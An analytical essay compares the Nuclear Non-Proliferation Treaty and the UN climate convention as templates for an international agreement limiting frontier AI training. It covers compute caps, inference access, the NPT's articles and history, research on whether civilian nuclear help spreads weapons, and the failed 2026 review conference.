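# Nuclear nonproliferation and climate equity as models for an international agreement to restrain AI

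## What an AI restraint bargain is, and the two treaties it might copy

An AI restraint bargain is an international agreement in which states limit the development of advanced AI and receive something in return. No such agreement is in force. People thinking about how to design one often look to older treaties in which many states accepted limits on something valuable. Two of these models differ sharply in what they offer. The nuclear precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which offers civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament to states that renounce nuclear weapons. The climate precedent is the UN climate convention, together with the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement that build on it. Under these agreements, all states share a common duty, but rich states are expected to do more.

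### What states would limit

The limits would fall on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Because these systems keep changing, a treaty that named particular models would soon be out of date. Some writers also include danger in the definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses the term for highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. Under that definition, a state could dispute whether the agreement covers a given model, which is one reason negotiators might prefer to base the limits on something they can count.

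The obvious candidate for a limit is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers train a model by running it over an enormous body of examples and adjusting its internal numbers a little each time. The arithmetic is done on AI chips, processors that perform many operations at once, and developers of frontier models install tens or hundreds of thousands of them in data centers. An inspector who knows how many chips ran, how fast and for how long can multiply these figures to get a fair estimate of training compute. Training compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, because better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

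Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy can modify the model and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Inference access gives the user less control, since the user only sends requests to a model on someone else's computers and gets answers back, without holding the weights. The difference is large for a state offered AI in exchange for restraint, because nobody can take back a copy of the weights, while a model's owner can monitor inference access, ration it, or cut it off in a diplomatic quarrel.

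### Who would give up what

The leading states, at present the United States and China, are already scaling up their training runs. They would agree to stop, giving up whatever military and commercial lead larger runs would have brought, and they would probably have to let inspectors near their data centers. The main benefit to each would be that its rival stops too.

A state with enough money, researchers and access to chips to catch up in AI would give up the option to do so. The value of that option depends on how likely the state was to use it, which nobody can verify, so its government has an incentive to demand a lot in return. The state would also have a grievance if the agreement capped training compute at the level of existing models, because today's leaders would stay ahead for as long as the cap lasted.

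States that only use AI would give something up too, though they seem to give up the least because they weren't going to train a frontier model. They would have to report their chips, perhaps accept limits on importing more, and depend on other countries for the most capable systems. They would also lose out if restraint delayed new medicines or economic growth. They could ask for benefit sharing, which means access to AI, computing power, skills or money derived from AI.

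### The two treaties

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The UN disarmament office's overview page, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, lists 191 member states, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) had tested a bomb before 1967 and count as nuclear-weapon states. All the others renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether civilian technology is going into weapons. In exchange they get the peaceful-use promise, an assurance that they may use civilian nuclear technology, and the disarmament promise, a duty to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The treaty is in poor shape. Its review conference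 in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). In November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the country's supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported (刁 and 沙达提 (2026), in *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*).

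Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, and it entered into force in 1994. It has 198 parties, 197 of them states. According to the secretariat's summary, UNFCCC's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, industrialized countries are the source of most past and current emissions, so they should do the most to cut emissions at home, pay for action in developing countries, and share technology. Developing countries take on lighter duties, and the convention accepts that their share of emissions will grow. This principle is called "common but differentiated responsibilities". The treaty is losing a very important member, the United States. Harvard EELP, the university's environmental and energy law program, describes the country as the largest historical emitter and dates its exit from the Paris Agreement to 27 January 2026. Its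 withdrawal from the convention itself takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026).

The two treaties place the first burden at opposite ends. Under the NPT the states without the dangerous technology abstain now, and the states that have it promise to negotiate about theirs later. Under the climate convention the states that did most to cause the problem are supposed to move first. An AI agreement on the nuclear pattern would therefore fall hardest on states that could catch up, and one on the climate pattern would fall hardest on the United States and China. (China would surely contest this, since the climate regime has long treated it as a developing country.)

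### What a precedent can be used for

Arguments about whether AI is "like" nuclear weapons often go wrong because the people arguing want different things from the comparison.

Some people want a mechanism they can copy. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) comes close to providing one. It examines the purpose, powers, governance and violations of five security arrangements, covering nuclear inspection, US–Russian arms reduction, chemical weapons, biological weapons and export controls. One of its lessons is that an AI agreement might attract members by sharing safe applications. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear safeguards, also supports peaceful nuclear energy, and the chemical weapons body supports peaceful chemistry. These examples are suggestive, but case studies of this kind show only that the benefits were offered,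 not how many states would have joined without them.

A precedent can also serve as a warning. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program under it until defectors exposed it. The lesson applies to AI if countries are as tempted to cheat and as hard to catch, whether or not models resemble pathogens.

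The remaining use of a precedent is as a source of arguments about fairness. In 1946 the United States put the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance, and infer that rivals will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. The technology hardly matters to this comparison, but the relation between the parties has to be similar, including who is ahead, how they got there, and what they ask of the rest.

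The three uses need different amounts of similarity. A blueprint needs the most, because a copied mechanism works only if the new technology behaves like the old one in the ways the mechanism depends on. The NPT could well be a poor blueprint for AI and still be a good source of complaints that an AI treaty will have to address.

### Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works in the fullest survey of how researchers use the nuclear analogy for AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, the preprint server arXiv and the wider web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with nuclear keywords such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace". Hatz then screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. Each included work had to be mainly about AI risks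 or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging seriously with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or argued for extending existing international law to particular AI applications such as weapons.

The 43 works cover the early control of a new technology, security strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Hatz's central finding is that these works use the analogy in several ways that don't require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing how AI competition differs. It also shows what is unlikely to work, so on this view, learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI counts as a result. Finally, it makes ambitious proposals possible to discuss, since governments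 in the 1940s considered handing atomic energy to an international body.

I find this persuasive as far as warnings go, but the method tilts towards the finding.

The 43 works in the review are mostly by people who had already found a use for the comparison. A writer who judged it useless would probably have offered no lessons for AI, and so would have been left out. No government has yet tried an AI treaty derived from the analogy, so "useful" here means useful for thinking. The climate regime appears in the review mainly through its scientific panel, as a possible model for an AI equivalent, and hardly at all as a bargain over who pays.

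Hatz sets out the critics' case against the nuclear analogy. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Software is harder to detect than nuclear material. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has settled the matter. AI also changes quickly and in ways that are hard to predict. Hatz also cites Sastry and colleagues, who favor controlling chips much as the nuclear regime controls uranium, but note that chips give off no detectable radiation and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

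Most of these differences weaken the case for the blueprint. Some may be manageable. Baker, in another of the reviewed works, argues that verification could become about as tractable as it was for nuclear arms if inspectors concentrate on hardware. The role of private companies is a broader problem because it affects the exchange itself. A government that promises other states access to frontier AI is promising something a company owns, and it would need the legal power to deliver.

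### Three tests and an invented state

Three features of advanced AI do most to decide how much of either treaty carries over.

AI is dual use, meaning that the same chips, and often the same model, can serve a hospital or an attacker. The NPT deals with a similar problem, since enriched uranium can be used in a reactor or a bomb. The climate regime doesn't face this problem, because a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whatever activity emits it. The test for each precedent is whether sharing AI's benefits in the same way would also spread its dangers.

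Concentrated production also matters. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues see chips as a point of control because, unlike data or algorithms, they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Emissions come from everywhere, so the climate regime needs nearly everyone's cooperation. With AI, a few suppliers might be able to impose restraint on others without offering much in return.

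The last is catastrophic potential. Climate damage is additive, meaning it grows with everyone's total emissions, so asking less of a small emitter does little harm. Some AI dangers may instead be weakest-link harms, where one state's failure can harm everyone. To the extent that they are, lenient terms for poorer states are much harder to defend, even if they seem fair.

A hypothetical middle-income state can illustrate these tests. It makes no chips and has imported all 5,000 of its advanced AI chips, which are in data centers that serve its universities, its hospitals and a few local firms. Its developers mostly adapt models that others have trained. It belongs to the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state and to the climate convention as a developing country.

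Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40 percent of this. The state's 5,000 chips would then do 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A company with 500,000 of the same chips, working at the same efficiency, would finish that run in under 22 hours. How much the state would give up by signing a treaty depends heavily on the cap. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would restrict what it could do, since it could reach that total in 58 days. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy all its chips for 19 months, so a cap at that level would rule out little that it was likely to do.

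Now a group of leading states invites the country to join. It would register its chips, admit inspectors and stay under the cap in return for inference access to frontier models and some money for computing. If it refuses, it may be unable to buy more chips. If it accepts, it will want to know what happens when the access stops, and the other members will want to know how quickly it could withdraw. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lets a member leave on three months' notice, about as long as the 90-day training run.

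## The nuclear bargain: renouncing weapons in return for peaceful use and disarmament

The exit clause is one of the NPT's eleven articles. Most disputes among its members since 1970 arise from seven of those articles, which the table summarizes from the text UNODA publishes.

| Article | Who owes it | What it comes to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Transfer nuclear weapons to nobody, and don't help a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them |
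| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Don't receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and don't seek help in making them |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states; all exporters | Accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities; export such material and specialized equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards |
| IV | All members | Respect each member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy; facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information |
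| VI | All members | Negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament |
| IX(3) | (a definition) | A nuclear-weapon state is one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 |
| X | (exit and duration) | A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests; after 25 years a majority decides how long the treaty continues |

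As a contract, the bargain is lopsided. The right to peaceful use depends on renunciation, since Article IV covers only activities "in conformity with Articles I and II", but renunciation itself is unconditional. If a non-nuclear state believes the five nuclear-weapon states have ignored Article VI, no clause lets it suspend its own duties or halt inspections until they comply. It can complain at the review conferences, which meet every five years, or leave the treaty.

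The five recognized nuclear-weapon states gave up little under the 1968 treaty. In Article I they promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone else, which they already had good reason not to do. The treaty does not require them to accept inspections, though all five have since voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspectors.

A state's duties under the treaty depend on whether it had exploded a nuclear device before the cutoff date. China had exploded its first in October 1964, so it and France could join as nuclear-weapon states even though both stayed out until 1992. India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built and joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. An amendment could in theory admit a sixth nuclear-weapon state, but Article VIII would require approval from a majority of all members,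 including each of the five nuclear-weapon states and every member then sitting on the IAEA's Board of Governors.

The cut-off date had passed eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush a test to qualify. An AI treaty that exempts existing large models would also need a cut-off date in the past, because a future one would give every ambitious developer a reason to finish a training run before it.

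### The right to peaceful use and the fuel cycle

The longest-running argument over Article IV is about how nuclear fuel is made. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that fissions easily. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons designers want about 90. The same centrifuges can produce both, and enriching uranium to 4 percent takes about three-quarters of the work of enriching it to 90. Reprocessing, the other sensitive technology, separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and the plutonium can be used in fresh fuel or in a bomb. A state with either technology can therefore follow every rule and still be close to a weapon. Specialists call the last quick move from permitted to forbidden work "breakout".

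Iran and many developing countries have long argued that the inalienable right covers these technologies. They reason that the right extends to "research, production and use" of nuclear energy, that production needs fuel, and that no article excludes any way of making it. The American interpretation has usually been narrower. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing "Rights" Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, for example, treats the Article IV right as qualified by the duties in Articles I and II. Exporters can also argue that a promise to facilitate the fullest *possible* exchange doesn't oblige anyone to make a particular sale.

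The treaty's text favors a broad reading of the right to peaceful nuclear energy and a narrow reading of the duty to supply the technology. It does not forbid a non-nuclear state to enrich uranium under inspection, but it does not entitle that state to a centrifuge plant from abroad either. The drafters also did not define "manufacture" in Article II, so lawyers can argue about how far a state may prepare to build a weapon before it breaks its promise.

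Exporters have settled much of this in practice through the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an informal club that now has 48 members and decides by consensus. They formed it after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a civilian reactor that Canada had supplied. In 1978 the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, and the group adopted the same condition in 1992 (Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). This condition goes further than Article III(2), which requires safeguards only on the exported items and the material they handle.

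Efforts to stop more states from making nuclear fuel have been less successful. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the suppliers to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that didn't already have it. The proposal failed to win consensus, and the Obama administration fell back on seeking such limits in some bilateral agreements (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) lists these "Gold Standard" agreements among several schemes of the period, alongside guarantees of fuel supply for states that would rather buy fuel than make it. The United Arab Emirates accepted the standard in 2009, but few other buyers have. For them, a ban on new fuel-makers would have created a second division between haves and have-nots, under a treaty article that provides for rights "without discrimination".

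India's case did more damage to the idea of an exchange. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT, yet the Bush administration sought full civil nuclear cooperation with it. The Heritage Foundation warned that this would turn the tension between Article IV and the treaty's prohibitions into a contradiction. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rules, which gave India access to reactors without requiring it to renounce weapons, as other states had done.

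The IAEA also gives help directly, through its technical cooperation program. Members contribute between €90 million and €100 million a year to the program's main fund, and about 150 countries and territories receive help, an average of well under €1 million each. Most of it goes to uses such as radiotherapy, crop breeding and water management. This help matters to a poor country's hospitals, but it can't be much of an incentive to give up a weapon. Politics also affects who receives it. States whose policies differ from Washington's are more likely to receive help, and receive more, while they sit on the agency's board or after they make concessions on nonproliferation. The larger benefits under Article IV come through commercial sales and bilateral deals, where the supplier chooses the customer.

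### Whether civilian help leads to weapons

If peaceful nuclear assistance brings states closer to a bomb, the treaty's main incentive to join works against its main purpose. Political scientists have tested whether it does for nearly two decades and still disagree, partly because they have measured different things.

The concern that civilian nuclear assistance spreads weapons rests largely on *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009), which assembled more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. In both its statistical tests and its case studies, countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programs and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. The kind of help made surprisingly little difference. Fuhrmann concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof", since even training scientists or supplying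 a research reactor raised the odds.

A guest post published by the Council on Foreign Relations lists examples of foreign nuclear help to countries that sought weapons. They include India's Canadian-supplied reactor, the French-supplied Osiraq reactor that Iraq probably meant for military use before Israel bombed it in 1981, and scientists from North Korea and South Africa who trained in the Soviet Union and the United States. These examples can't establish whether such help makes weapons programs more likely, because the list leaves out the countries that received the same help and built no weapons.

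Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig's own research had attributed the danger more narrowly to transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation program. According to Miller's summary, they linked proliferation to one part of the program, its projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, which is much less alarming than a finding against the whole program. Hymans (2011) differed most from Fuhrmann, arguing that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper developing countries' capacity to make weapons.

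Miller then asked a simpler question than Fuhrmann had: are countries with nuclear power programs more likely to seek the bomb? Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries built, inherited or began building power reactors and never pursued weapons. Of the countries that did pursue weapons after 1954, only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan had already begun an energy program. Only Argentina already had a power reactor running, and scholars debate whether it ever intended to build a bomb.

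The statistical part covers every country in every year from 1954 to 2000. In a year when a country had a power reactor in operation, its chance of starting a weapons program was 0.17 percent, against 0.25 percent otherwise. If reactors under construction are counted, the chance is higher for countries with reactors, at 0.51 percent against 0.20 percent (p = 0.10). Multiplying these rates by the number of observations gives only about four starts in one group and eleven in the other, and moving Iran from one group to the other would change the result a good deal. Iran's classification is doubtful because work on its reactor had stopped when its weapons program began.

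Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have reactors and better able to build bombs, so Miller also ran nine regression models, most of which controlled for wealth, industry or politics. The coefficient for nuclear energy was negative in seven models and was not statistically significant at the 95 percent level in any of the nine. In the least favorable estimate with industrial controls, the odds of seeking weapons were 40 percent higher in countries with energy programs. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Of the 17 weapons programs since 1954, four of the nine in countries with energy programs succeeded, compared with three of the eight in countries without them.

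With so few cases, these numbers can't rule out a moderate effect, as Miller acknowledges. They do make a large one hard to believe.

Much of the conflict between Fuhrmann's findings and Miller's comes from their different measures. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began a power reactor. A government that wants to keep the option of a bomb has a reason to sign such agreements, so counting them may partly measure ambition to build one. Miller deliberately left out research reactors and training, so his results can't show whether those contribute to proliferation. It is quite possible that small, loosely supervised help does more harm than a power station.

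Miller's explanation for the weak link between nuclear power and weapons matters more for AI than the estimate itself. A power program attracts foreign intelligence services and IAEA inspectors, who can watch its reactors, purchases and people. It also makes a state more vulnerable to sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power programs, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those twelve belonged to the NSG. A buyer that broke its promises risked losing its electricity. To avoid this scrutiny and vulnerability, Israel, North Korea and Syria pursued weapons without a civilian power program, and Iraq nearly succeeded in doing the same after 1981 with enrichment technology that few outsiders knew it had.

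Sharing nuclear technology has a comparatively good record where recipients accepted inspection and continued to depend on the supplier. In AI terms, that is closer to providing inference access than to giving away model weights. We can infer little from this record about sharing without those conditions. The dependence that makes the arrangement safe is also what a recipient would most like to escape, and a government worried about it will want to make its own fuel.

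### The disarmament promise and the lost renewal

Article VI contains the treaty's only duty meant to narrow the gap between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, and its drafters gave it the softest wording. All members must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, but the article sets no deadline, requires no result and creates no body to judge whether they are doing so.

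In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, interpreted the disarmament duty more strictly, finding unanimously that states must both pursue disarmament negotiations and conclude them. But the opinion was advisory and set no deadline. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, sued nuclear-armed states to enforce the duty. The court could take up only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan, and it dismissed all three in 2016, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the islands filed.

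The treaty's time limit gave non-nuclear states better leverage than their legal argument did. The draft that the superpowers presented in 1967 had no end date, but the signed version ran for 25 years, after which a majority of members would choose whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. So in 1995 the five nuclear-weapon states needed the votes of the states that were waiting for them to disarm.

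The members extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote. In return, the non-nuclear states got a strengthened review process, a set of principles that included finishing a treaty against nuclear testing by 1996, and a resolution in favor of a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Governments finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it still isn't in force because nine states that must ratify it haven't, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026). The Middle East zone doesn't exist. The non-nuclear states had traded a decision with a fixed date, which they controlled, for more promises of the kind they already had.

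The threat to let the NPT lapse was never very credible, because each state that voted to end the treaty would also have released its own neighbors from their promises. But the members could have renewed it for ten or 25 years instead of indefinitely, and said what they expected to see by the next vote. A second 25-year term would have ended in 2020, shortly before the last treaty limits on American and Russian arsenals ran out. Now a dissatisfied member can only withdraw, which it would have to do alone and which other governments would read as a sign that it wants a bomb. The middle-income state with 5,000 chips should consider this before it signs anything permanent. If its own restraint has no end date but its access to frontier models must be renewed every few years, the supplier will have all the leverage at each renewal.

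The later record fits this account. At the 2000 review conference, members agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and the conference called for bringing the test ban into force, concluding a treaty within five years to end the production of bomb material, making arms reductions irreversible, and preserving the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. The United States left the missile-defense treaty in 2002, and negotiations on the bomb-material treaty haven't started.

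Frustrated non-nuclear states wrote their own treaty. In 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons and has been in force since 2021. It has more than 70 parties, but none is a nuclear-armed state or an ally that relies on American nuclear weapons for protection. The treaty's supporters have shown how many governments reject the present division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, but they have nothing that the nuclear states need.

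Arsenals did shrink. The world had a little under 40,000 warheads when the NPT opened for signature and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986. It now has roughly 12,000, nearly nine-tenths of them American or Russian. It's hard to credit Article VI with much of this. The two governments made the big reductions in bilateral agreements when the Cold War ended, because they wanted to save money and lower the risk of war. The last of those agreements, New START, has expired without a replacement. The Arms Control Association adds that China is expanding its arsenal, that France has announced an increase, that the United States has threatened to resume test explosions, and that the five are not negotiating with each other. The association campaigns for disarmament and can be expected to put the case strongly, but these are matters of public record. It is difficult to see how any of the five could claim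 to be meeting Article VI in 2026.

### Whether it was an exchange

Only one state, North Korea, has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and its complaint was not that the five nuclear-weapon states had failed to disarm. This is evidence against the usual description of the treaty as a grand bargain, which suggests that non-nuclear states gave up weapons because of what they were offered. If they had, many of them should have tried to leave after two generations without the promised disarmament.

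The chronology also fits poorly with the exchange account. President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" in 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before the treaty. The superpowers were sharing civilian technology well before most states had renounced nuclear weapons. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) introduces research by Colgan and Miller on this period, when Washington and Moscow dropped their secrecy and began to share nuclear technology with allies such as France and China. Soon afterwards they created the IAEA together to put safeguards on such help.

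Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), build a theory around that shared interest. Both superpowers had learned early that new nuclear states disrupt alliances. Each therefore wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even among its own friends, but could do so only if the other did the same. Coe and Vaynman document how the superpowers colluded in negotiating and enforcing the NPT, and check the theory against data on how the two reacted when states failed to join or comply. On this view, the treaty resembles a cartel agreement with many outside signatories.

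Miller reports that in the 1970s the United States opposed planned sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. In every case it wholly or partly succeeded, either stopping the sale or getting stronger safeguards. South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection, so they had little choice about complying, and the fullest possible exchange of technology played no part.

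The bargain still matters in this theory. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could coerce a few states only because most of the others complied willingly. Verdier reaches a related conclusion in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* by modeling proliferation as a large number of prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals, pairs of states that would both be safer without the bomb but each fear that the other will get it. In his model, the superpowers can combine threats with bribes and supplement the general treaty with bilateral deals.

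Verdier's starting point also helps to explain why so many states stayed in the NPT after the five failed to disarm. A non-nuclear state benefits from the treaty mainly because its neighbors also renounce nuclear weapons and inspectors check that they comply. This benefit comes from the other non-nuclear states rather than from the five. A country with a worrying neighbor and no serious prospect of a bomb is therefore better off in the treaty even if nobody ever dismantles a warhead.

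There was also some real bargaining. The superpowers' draft of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. They added Article VI, on disarmament, the following January because non-aligned states insisted on it. The best reading is probably that the two superpowers decided there would be a treaty, the other states negotiated over its terms, and those terms reduced the number of states that would have to be coerced.

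The Baruch Plan failed because the shared interest was missing. In June 1946 the United States was the only nuclear power. Its advisers had just concluded in the Acheson-Lilienthal report that atomic weapons and atomic energy relied on the same industry. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, therefore wanted international control to start at the uranium mine. He also wanted to prevent the great powers from vetoing the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its own program at the start. The Soviet Union instead proposed banning bombs and destroying existing ones before setting up controls. The Security Council never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

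On paper, Baruch's offer was far more generous than the NPT, since it would have eliminated all national arsenals. But it would have required the Soviet Union, the only serious rival to the United States, to accept inferiority for an unknown period and trust the Americans to give up their own weapons. By 1968 the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and was negotiating alongside the United States. The two could agree because the treaty let both keep their arsenals and put the burden on other countries, which have resented this ever since.

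The lesson for AI depends on whether the United States and China see themselves in the position that the United States and the Soviet Union held in 1946 or in 1968. If one of them expects a cap to freeze it in second place, generous terms for other countries won't help much. If both have enough AI capability and fear newcomers more than each other, a treaty becomes much easier to reach, though the rest of the world could also much more easily call it a cartel.

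### The 2026 Review Conference and the nine nuclear states

The shared interest behind the NPT has weakened. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that great-power cooperation historically underpinned the whole regime and that competition between the United States, China and Russia is now eroding it. The eleventh Review Conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, gave some support to that view.

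Diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks negotiating an eight-page draft, the Arms Control Association reports. On the first day, the United States objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice presidents. The final dispute was over paragraph 15, which said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats said privately that the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that the draft no longer included an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

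Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, takes a calmer view. Each of the last three conferences broke down over a single regional issue. In 2015 the issue was a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, which the United States blocked, and in 2022 it was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Goodman concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues, even if they cannot ignore them. Goodman has a point, but Viet himself spoke of difficulties in more than one section of the draft. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, finds continuing divisions on disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the deal.

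The treaty has survived earlier review conferences that ended without an agreed substantive text, including those of 1980, 1990 and 2005. Inspectors work under agreements between the IAEA and each state, which stay in force whatever the outcome of a conference. A failed conference mainly hurts the non-nuclear states, who have no other regular occasion to question all five nuclear-weapon states about Article VI. That may be why the summary of Arms Control Today's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) warns that the review process is becoming irrelevant, a narrower complaint than calling the treaty itself irrelevant.

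Some forecasts in the 1960s predicted 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within twenty years, but almost sixty years later there are nine. Besides the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes, they are India, Israel and Pakistan, which are not members, and North Korea, which tested its first bomb after announcing that it had left. No state has built a nuclear weapon while still a member that had promised not to. However, Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programs while they were members, which gave inspectors good reason to ask for stronger powers.

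The treaty is not the only reason so few states have nuclear weapons. Many states had no enemy threatening enough to justify building a bomb, or had a nuclear-armed ally, and weapons programs are expensive. Researchers disagree about how much the treaty contributed beyond such factors. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that the regime reduced proliferation substantially, and they note that earlier studies had found otherwise. Even by modest estimates of its effect, the NPT has done far better at preventing new states from getting nuclear weapons than at disarming the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes. This has remained true for decades since non-nuclear states gave up their vote on renewal.

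Iran could change that. It has pressed the broad reading of Article IV harder than any other member, and the IAEA's board has found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. Two nuclear-armed states then attacked Iranian facilities under those safeguards. By October the agency had reported Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Arms Control Today, and in November a powerful body in Tehran asked for a review of Iran's NPT membership. The treaty contains no promise that nuclear-armed states won't attack members that have renounced the bomb, and non-nuclear states have complained about this omission since the 1960s. Governments thinking about their own position can compare Iran with North Korea, which left the treaty, built nuclear weapons, and has not had its reactors bombed.

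## The climate bargain: common but differentiated responsibilities

Unlike the NPT, the climate convention comes close to releasing developing countries from their duties if developed countries neglect theirs. Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" whether developed countries provide the money and technology they owe. This can be read as a legal condition or only as a forecast, but in practice it gives a developing country that falls short a credible excuse.

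The middle-income state with 5,000 AI chips would gain a lot from such a clause. If it lost access to frontier models, it could stop observing the cap on training compute without leaving the agreement. The other members would like the clause less, because any dispute over access could then weaken the cap.

Article 4.7 of the UNFCCC applies a principle from Article 3.1. Under that principle, states should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", so developed countries should take the lead. Even the poorest members must still report their emissions and have some program for dealing with climate change.

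### Two reasons for asking more of the rich

The first reason is past contribution to the harm. In the convention's preamble, governments acknowledged this contribution and noted that emissions per person in developing countries were still low. Much of the carbon dioxide from burning coal stays in the air for centuries, so emissions from British factories in 1900 are still warming the planet a little. The second reason is present ability to pay. A poor country, unlike a rich one, may be unable to replace its power stations without giving up schools or hospitals.

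In 1992 the countries most able to act on climate change were roughly the same ones that had emitted the most, so negotiators didn't have to choose which of these was the reason those countries should lead. The United States chose anyway. At the Rio summit that year, it attributed its leading role to its wealth, expertise and experience, and rejected any interpretation of the principle that would make it liable for its past emissions.

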